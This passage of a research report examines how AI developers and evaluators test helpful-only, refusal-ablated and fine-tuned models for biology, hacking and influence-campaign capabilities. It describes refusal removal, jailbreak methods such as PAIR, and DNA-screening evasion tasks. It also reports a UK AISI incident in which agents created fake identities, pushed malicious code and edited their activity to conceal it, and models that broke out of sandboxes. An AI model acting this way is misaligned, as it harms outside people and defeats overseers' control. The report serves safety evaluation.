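| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% (consensus of experts), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
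| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline, but this comparison is rough. The baseline is approximate, and a language model graded the answers against a rubric, which may favor long and thorough writing.

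The other three tests consist of harmless-looking questions, which the released model seldom refused. Its weakest results were on troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA it scored below the median expert's 42%, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for troubleshooting.

For comparison, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, a closed model it had judged to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. OpenAI's model card instead shows o3 ahead on Tacit Knowledge. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference means little.

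The two models scored closer together in outside tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions. Fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same score as o3 on these, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, then the strongest open-weight model for comparison. Two of the sets had 101 and 70 questions. A score near 50% on 101 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a lead of this size on a single set could easily be chance. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and questioned the models by hand. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth" across the whole assessment.

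### Hacking: nothing to unlock

Training for hacking had much less effect. The fine-tuned model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and was 3 percentage points below o3's.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must chain several steps into a complete attack. Wallace and colleagues expected a security professional to be able to solve all five. Every model scored zero without hints. The paper implies that hints produced some successes, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them.

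Wallace and colleagues' main explanation is that the original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, so a few hundred more challenges were unlikely to change much.

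To raise the score, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful solutions and had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how much that would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

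Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If p is 10% and the attempts are fully independent (α = 1), 12 attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so that α is 0.5, those 12 attempts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance drops to 31%.

By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the model card describes only 16 attempts per challenge.

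### What each stage added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and browsing. Removing refusals mattered most on Gryphon Free Response. The other biology tests had few refusals to remove, so any gains there must have come mainly from browsing and specialist training. In hacking, removing refusals brought no improvement, and specialist training brought little or no measurable improvement.

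For gpt-oss, then, testing a helpful-only variant with a browser would have shown most of what the full procedure showed. That may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not expect further training to change its general abilities dramatically. An attacker could gain more from further training if the developer had trained the model less thoroughly.

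The experiment also included a small test of whether withholding knowledge from a model limits what an attacker can recover. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models still performed about equally well on biology.

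*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where data filtering was ineffective, in contrast to O'Brien's own experiments with filtered models. The two findings are compatible because O'Brien's team tried to remove all the relevant text, whereas a model trained on half as much biology can still learn most of it. The o4-mini comparison tests only the effect of halving the biology data, not OpenAI's filter for hazardous text.

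### Unpublished thresholds

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of them and marked six as highly urgent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

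In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, added training data on protocol errors, and reported refusals separately from other failures. It also added TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online, so a model could not have memorized them.

METR considered five of its six urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides this through a "holistic process". It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them.

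This is a serious gap because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not. TroubleshootingBench strengthens the case that both o3 and fine-tuned gpt-oss were below High, since they fell short of its expert baseline too. But outsiders still can't check how far below High either model was, or which result would have changed the decision.

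### Untuned rivals, limited data and proxy tests

Wallace and colleagues raise most of the obvious objections themselves. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss and compared it with the released versions of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On Gryphon Free Response, the other models had no browsing, and OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals. The other models' scores therefore understate what an attacker could get from them.

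The researchers reply that they lacked the resources to fine-tune every rival, and that most of the differences in setup favored gpt-oss. A rival that still matched it was therefore at least as capable. This is a good defense of their conclusion that the release would add little. On Gryphon Free Response, for example, all three rivals were within the margin of error of fine-tuned gpt-oss despite their disadvantages. But the same bias makes the lead over DeepSeek hard to interpret, since similar training might have let DeepSeek catch up. The results also include no worst-case estimate for the rivals.

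Another objection, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that a real attacker might have better data and tools. The hacking data covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with a basic terminal and browser, although other researchers had improved results by dividing a task among several cooperating agents. More pretraining on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have helped.

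OpenAI's evidence that extra effort would gain little is limited to the methods it tried. In biology, having several copies of the model vote on multiple-choice answers did not raise the score. In hacking, the alternative methods added at most four points. OpenAI declined a recommendation to apply such methods to every test because it expected them to add little. These results make an easy large gain less likely, but "worst case" is still too strong a term for the scores, which are better read as a lower bound on what this attacker could achieve.

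Most of the tests are also proxies for steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck. Wallace and colleagues argue that a poor score on the hacking tests is strong evidence that a model lacks necessary skills, while a good score doesn't prove it is dangerous. This makes the zeros on the cyber ranges convincing. The biology results are more mixed, with high scores on knowledge and low scores on troubleshooting.

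In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step toward an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. Guerra also points out that a model might help in other ways, such as by motivating someone, and that nobody has a good way to test the whole path. A question set can therefore both miss some kinds of help and exaggerate the importance of others.

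### Marginal and absolute risk

The absolute risk of a release is all the harm the model makes possible, and its marginal risk is the part of that harm people could not cause with existing tools. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, on the grounds that it could not meaningfully intervene after releasing the weights. This reasoning is debatable, because the inability to recall a model is also a reason to be stricter about absolute risk.

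The marginal risk of releasing a model can fall without any change to the model if other companies release similar ones. SecureBio compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. Before OpenAI had finished its own assessment, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI then found to be competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. Those releases lowered the estimated marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss.

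This creates a problem over many releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test, a score of 60 would be dangerous, and each new release adds 4 points. Every developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly better than those already available, yet the fifth release reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to consider both kinds of risk. An absolute threshold would stop the fifth release. Used alone, however, it would also block a sixth model no more capable than the fifth, even if the fifth were already available and blocking the sixth would prevent little harm.

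OpenAI assessed both absolute and marginal risk, but its argument about absolute risk depended on thresholds that nobody outside the company could examine. The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ended by noting that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is a claim about marginal risk.

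Neither measure includes the benefits of a release. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that such models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Someone who agrees might tolerate a higher absolute risk in hacking, where defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws, but the argument is harder to make for biological weapons.

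### Tests of later open-weight models

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They found no standard procedure for such tests, and worried that without one, developers could rely on superficial safeguards that look good only in an unaltered model.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the most detailed government test of a later model. They tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not report any fine-tuning, but it says the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. Refusals therefore probably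 did not lower its measured cyber capabilities much, as with gpt-oss in hacking.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this area a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

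The institutes also used a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks could be harder to attack.

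A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's cyber ranges without hints. Kimi K3 was tested on different ranges, so the results don't measure the rate of progress, but they do illustrate how marginal risk can mislead. Kimi K3 was a moderate improvement on the previous open-weight leader, yet it completed an entire simulated attack. A well-funded attacker may be able to get higher scores from it, because the institutes reported no malicious fine-tuning. The small gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss are weak reassurance, since a stronger model could respond differently.

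Other recent tests cover only the first half of OpenAI's procedure. RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were close to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put requests from a would-be terrorist to more than 130 models. Every model whose refusals had been ablated failed. Llama 3.1 8B's safety score, which reflects compliance rather than capability, was 97 out of 100 for the official version and about 3 after refusal ablation.

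The closest parallel to the second half involves Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, out of the training data so that the model would be poor at tasks involving those viruses. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* describes an outside test of that safeguard by adversarial fine-tuning. Training on 110 sequences from viruses that infect humans partly restored the missing capabilities, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*.

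Training on specialist data made a clear difference for Evo 2 but added little for gpt-oss. This is probably because Evo 2's developers had withheld the data that the fine-tuning supplied, while gpt-oss had already learned much of what OpenAI tried to teach it. Evaluators testing a model whose main safeguard is a lack of knowledge should therefore put most of their effort into specialist training. Attackers may also need less skill than OpenAI assumed. GovAI argues that fine-tuning a model like Evo 2 used to require experience in computational biology, and that AI coding assistants are lowering that requirement.

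## Helpful-only variants of closed models in the tests of 2026

Only the company that developed a closed model can make a helpful-only variant of it, unless the company sells fine-tuning. In 2026 an outside evaluator published results from a variant of an OpenAI model, and Anthropic published results from variants of several of its own models. Most of these results concern biology and online manipulation, where the finished models often refuse requests.

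### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organizations on June 26, 2026. Before the release, SecureBio tested the model for abilities relevant to biological misuse, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for the launch candidate, which SecureBio understood to be representative of the model OpenAI would release, and for a "railfree" variant of the same checkpoint. SecureBio uses "railfree" to mean a helpful-only model with no filters around it.

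SecureBio had also worked without OpenAI's filters in April, when it tested two early versions of GPT-5.5. Even with the filters off, the GPT-5.6 launch candidate's trained refusals got in the way twice:

| Test | Version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Four sets of expert-level biology questions | Launch candidate | Beat every human expert on all four |
| Rebuilding published biology AI tools from their papers | Launch candidate | Recovered 82% of the original tools' performance |
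| Protein design | Launch candidate | Best result on every task it attempted, but refused the top-level planning |
| Getting past DNA-synthesis screening | Launch candidate | Refused |
| Getting past DNA-synthesis screening | Railfree | Highest score so far |
| Open-ended questioning by SecureBio's scientists | Railfree | Useful to experts, but still needed human judgment |

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In the screening task, a model must design sequences that would get past these checks. The railfree variant got past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. An evaluator with only the launch candidate would have recorded a zero on this task, even though the underlying model outperformed everything SecureBio had tested before. The same thing happened with gpt-oss on OpenAI's long-answer biology test.

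The high score is less alarming than it sounds. SecureBio notes that the approach was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out. Other leading models with safeguards also refused the task, so the variant's record does not show how it compares with some of the strongest models.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio's DNA-screening evaluation, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company intends to drop it. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that the results don't show whether the designs would work biologically, because the automatic grader can reject valid approaches and pass useless ones. SecureBio may have scored GPT-5.6 Sol in a different way, but a high score on such a task is better evidence that a model can evade a screening program than that it can produce a pathogen.

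### The planning steps

The protein-design refusals are harder to interpret because the model refused only part of the test. If a model scores 90% on four of five equally weighted steps and refuses the fifth, its true average could be from 72% to 92%.

The problem is worse when later steps depend on the refused one. If the evaluator supplies the missing plan, some of the hardest work has been done for the model, but without a plan the model may score zero on everything that follows. A person with the right software but little experience would also probably need the most help with planning. SecureBio avoids a misleading average by describing the model as the best on every task it did not refuse, but readers still can't tell how well the model plans, which running the railfree variant on the refused steps would show.

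SecureBio's scientists used the helpful-only variant for their own open-ended questioning. They found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks (research with both harmless and harmful applications), but its judgment was limited, so a person still had to guide it.

SecureBio also tested the safeguards after the limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models on this test refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with filters. The launch candidate's outright refusal of the DNA task was therefore a poor predictor of how the released model would treat dangerous requests in general.

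OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Earlier, OpenAI had to test whether gpt-oss, which it compared with a helpful-only o3, stayed below that level. Once a company treats a model as High, the helpful-only variant's scores matter less for classifying the model and more for deciding how strong its safeguards need to be.

### Biology tests at Anthropic

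Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts that a novel weapons project would need.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower results in three kinds of test: expert red teaming (in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help), trials of how much the model helps people, and the automated tests for CB-1. It therefore took several of the reported scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, or checkpoint. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. These involve predicting the properties of RNA sequences and of the shells of harmless viruses used in gene therapy, which look like ordinary research, so refusals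 were presumably rare. (A summary elsewhere in the card gives the final snapshot as the source of all the results, which conflicts with this more detailed account.)

The red teamers generally used the helpful-only snapshot, with web search and research tools. The biologists rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. The ratings are rough because the panel was small and its scores varied widely.

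The automated CB-1 tests include two long virology tasks, on which Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts average 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1 and applies the corresponding protections.

An earlier snapshot differs from the released model in more than its refusals, so a difference in their scores could come from the missing harmlessness training or from whatever the final model learned afterwards. The earlier version isn't always weaker. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a statement in Anthropic's card for the next model that METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released in November.

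For Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests because it did not expect the model to be more dangerous than Mythos 5. It tested several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. This is a sensible way to guard against refusals, but it tends to overestimate capability slightly, because the highest score is partly luck. If three versions are equally able and each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest of the three will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

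A bias that small can still matter near a threshold. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on the first virology task, so the choice of snapshot could easily have put it on either side of 0.80. Small differences between models are even less reliable. On the virology questions with images, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 0.59 to 0.56 in the July card. Anthropic then updated the test's software, and in the September card Mythos 5 led 0.59 to 0.55.

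The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, and the high virology scores make that plausible. But a developer could easily report the variant's compliance rate beside each score, so that readers could judge how much refusals affected it.

### Influence campaigns

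In Anthropic's influence-campaign test, a helpful-only variant gets simulated social media platforms and tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking the response. It must run a campaign lasting several weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit its activity. The campaign's aim is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other.

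The company runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest level, out of 32:

| Helpful-only variant | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The fully trained versions refused both scenarios. All five rows come from models without their usual refusals, so this comparison is fairer than OpenAI's, which tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss against rivals that had not been fine-tuned.

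In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real manipulation campaign. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also build relationships with people, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

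Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, for two reasons. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between models near the threshold. Copies of Claude also played the campaign's targets, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

The second reason is persuasive, because Tier 2 partly depends on effects that only human participants can show. But it would have applied equally to a low score, and a near-maximum score should still make Tier 2 seem more likely. Removing the refusals solved one measurement problem but exposed the test's limited realism. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and continuing to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime.

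### What "no safeguards" means

Anthropic describes its variants in several ways. Both cards define the helpful-only version as one without "any safeguards". In the biology tests, it is a snapshot with "harmlessness safeguards removed", and in the influence tests, it has "reduced harmlessness training". All three descriptions could refer to the same model, but they suggest different procedures. A developer might leave out the harmlessness training, do less of it, or train the finished model to stop refusing. The resulting models could differ in how often they still refuse and how closely they match the released model.

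Mythos 5.1 is not a helpful-only model, although Anthropic at one point describes it as having "no safeguards". It differs from Fable 5.1 only in its looser filters, and in tests without the production filters it refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and about 86% of malicious computer-use tasks. Refusals can therefore still make its capability scores too low.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled". That phrase could mean only that Anthropic had switched off the filters, not that it had removed the model's trained refusals. The distinction may not matter much for finding bugs, since Claude models seldom refuse security work that has a legitimate use, but it would matter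 a great deal for a test on biological weapons.

### What the rules ask for

If misusers can get around a model's refusals, a developer that tested only the version that refuses would have trouble meeting the elicitation standard in the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets its obligations under the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Under it, Anthropic has outside evaluators test different versions of a model, "for example with harmlessness training, without it, or both". This goes further than offering them only the public product, but the wording appears to let Anthropic choose the version.

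Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to regularly testing its models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the results. As with OpenAI's thresholds for gpt-oss, outsiders can't easily tell what result would change the decision. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what score would have counted as reaching it. A helpful-only variant makes a score more accurate but doesn't help outsiders decide what the score should lead to.

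### Outside testers

Developers have a reasonable security case for restricting access to these variants. A helpful-only model without filters is the version a misuser would most want, and someone could steal any outside account that has access to it. Giving outsiders an account is much less dangerous than giving them the weights, because the company can record prompts and close the account. The risk grows with the model's abilities, so access arrangements that were safe for one model may be unsafe for its successor.

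Anthropic tightened its rules in 2026 as its models became more capable, and it now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on. If this applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, the classifiers could block an evaluator's questions even when the evaluator has a variant without trained refusals. SecureBio faced neither trained refusals nor blocking classifiers when it tested the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol.

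An outside test in Anthropic's card shows that active filters can badly distort a result. The security company Gray Swan tried to hijack Fable 5.1 with malicious instructions hidden in material it read while coding. The attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time, but the filters had sent 95% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against that model. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

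Government testers have had unusually good access. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. As a trusted testing partner, UK AISI can also have the developers' filters switched off. Neither arrangement necessarily gives it a helpful-only model.

That access became less certain in September 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although similar organizations in the United States had received it, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. A UK government spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the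 week before.

Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. In June, the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports that some British officials suspected the US government had also asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, but nobody had confirmed this. The decision may not have been about security, or the concern may have been foreign access to the model rather than testing without safeguards.

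Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not receive the next models from either company. The exclusion ended at least at Anthropic, where UK AISI was one of the three organizations that tested the 5.2 model before its release in November, according to Help Net Security. But an evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill, and possibly on another country's export policy, can't promise its own government that it will test every important model.

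### The July 2026 incident

Testing without safeguards can cause harm. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute ran a challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

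In 10 of the runs, UK AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

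UK AISI does not call these models helpful-only. It says it did not tell the agents to avoid such behavior partly because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed these instructions. The models had therefore probably kept their refusal training. That training mainly teaches a model to decline harmful requests from a user, but here the user had asked only for a solution to a security exercise. The agents came up with the deception themselves while working on it.

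By these numbers, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Agents still went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs. UK AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

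The behavior began on July 25, but UK AISI's security team did not detect it until July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. UK AISI has since decided to add live monitoring, restrict internet access unless it is justified for a test, and check that the intended solution works.

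Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and gave them tasks that mostly required breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. This drop is weak grounds for relaxing containment, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

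A helpful-only variant probably needs at least as much containment as the models in the July incident, since it is less likely to stop when a task turns harmful. The form of containment depends on the test. When the model answers virology questions, it produces only text, so the evaluator mainly has to control who can read the answers and who can use the model. In a hacking test, the model acts on computers, and the evaluator should assume that it will try anything the network allows. It is safest to copy the necessary tools into a closed network beforehand. This makes the test a little less realistic, because a real attacker would have the internet, but it prevents the model from affecting people outside the test.

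## How the alteration can distort the score

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals can also damage its abilities or change its other behavior, and it usually leaves some refusals in place. A helpful-only variant's score can therefore be a poor estimate of what the released model can do.

### Splitting a score into refusals and ability

Suppose a released model refuses 60% of the questions in a test and answers 70% of the rest correctly. After an evaluator fine-tunes it, the new variant refuses only 5% but answers 63% of the rest correctly.

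| Model | Refuses | Right when it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 70% | 28% |
| Variant | 5% | 63% | about 60% |
| Undamaged model that never refuses | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the questions the original model answers are typical of the whole test. If they are, the variant's score is about 10 points too low. Leftover refusals lower it by 3.5 points (0.05 × 0.70), and lost ability lowers it by another 6.65 (0.95 × 0.07). Testing the variant was still worthwhile, because the original model's score was 42 points too low.

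If the original refuses mostly hard questions, the variant may not be damaged. Suppose the original gets 70% right on the questions it answers, but would get only 58% right on those it refuses. Its true average would then be 63%, the same as the variant's. The evaluator can check for damage by scoring both models on only the questions that both answered. An undamaged variant should still get about 70% of those right.

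This comparison needs a large test. With 100 questions, the original model answers only 40. A score based on 40 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, which is as large as the loss in the example. The evaluator would need several hundred answered questions to measure such a loss reliably, though fewer if the two models mostly get the same questions right. The comparison also can't detect damage that affects only the questions the original model refuses.

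### Lost ability

Researchers can measure damage on refused questions if they choose which questions the model refuses. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then got around the refusals and checked whether the answers were still right. They used 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and a set of harder competition problems.

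They made Llama 3.1 models refuse one of these subjects, either by telling them to in the system prompt or by fine-tuning them on refusals. They then tried eight ways of getting answers, most of which changed only the prompt. For each, they calculated the share of the model's original accuracy that it lost, counting only the questions it answered:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

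In the worked example, this is (70 − 63) / 70, or 10%.

Some prompting methods reduced accuracy far more than that. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the grade-school problems right. With PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers, accuracy fell by 91%, to roughly 8%. The rewriting may have caused some of this loss, since it can drop information needed to solve the problem. On the hardest competition problems, PAIR cut accuracy by more than 80%. The 405-billion-parameter model generally lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

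Fine-tuning and filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers both largely preserved accuracy in biology and mathematics. But when the system prompt caused the refusals, the example-filled prompts got answers to the biology questions less than 20% of the time. How often a method worked did not reliably predict how much ability the model kept. In biology, PAIR and fine-tuning succeeded about equally often, but PAIR reduced accuracy much more.

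These results favor fine-tuning over elaborate jailbreaks, but they probably make fine-tuning look less damaging than it usually is. Nikolić and colleagues trained the models on proper answers in the subject they had refused, which could have made up for any damage. Anti-refusal training often uses worse answers, such as those from the uncensored Llama 2 that Zhan and colleagues used to train GPT-4. FAR.AI's fine-tuned models typically lost 10 to 30 points in the quality of their trivia answers.

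The researchers had also just added the refusals that they were removing. To test a developer's own safety training, they reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs, drugs and similar topics, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with versions of the same problems about unicorns and magic potions. The researchers did not try fine-tuning on this model, so the experiment doesn't show how much ability a model keeps when fine-tuning removes refusals its developer trained into it.

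The evidence on refusal ablation is mixed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured the ordinary abilities of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B before and after ablation. Two of the versions had extra training, called SEAM and TAR, meant to protect them from harmful fine-tuning.

| Version | Alpaca before | Alpaca after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
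|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6 | 34.5 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| With SEAM | 31.3 | 35.1 | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| With TAR | 28.9 | 21.6 | 47.4% | 48.4% |

Three of the six scores fell and three rose, and the MMLU changes are all small. The Alpaca score measures how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, so a rise of 3 or 4 points might reflect a change in style rather than better answers. The 7.3-point drop for the TAR version is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that ablation can do more damage to a model trained to resist tampering.

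A larger study found that ablation usually does little harm but occasionally does a great deal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used several ablation methods to make 42 altered versions of ten open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Averaged over five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming, the altered versions scored between 4.2 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the originals.

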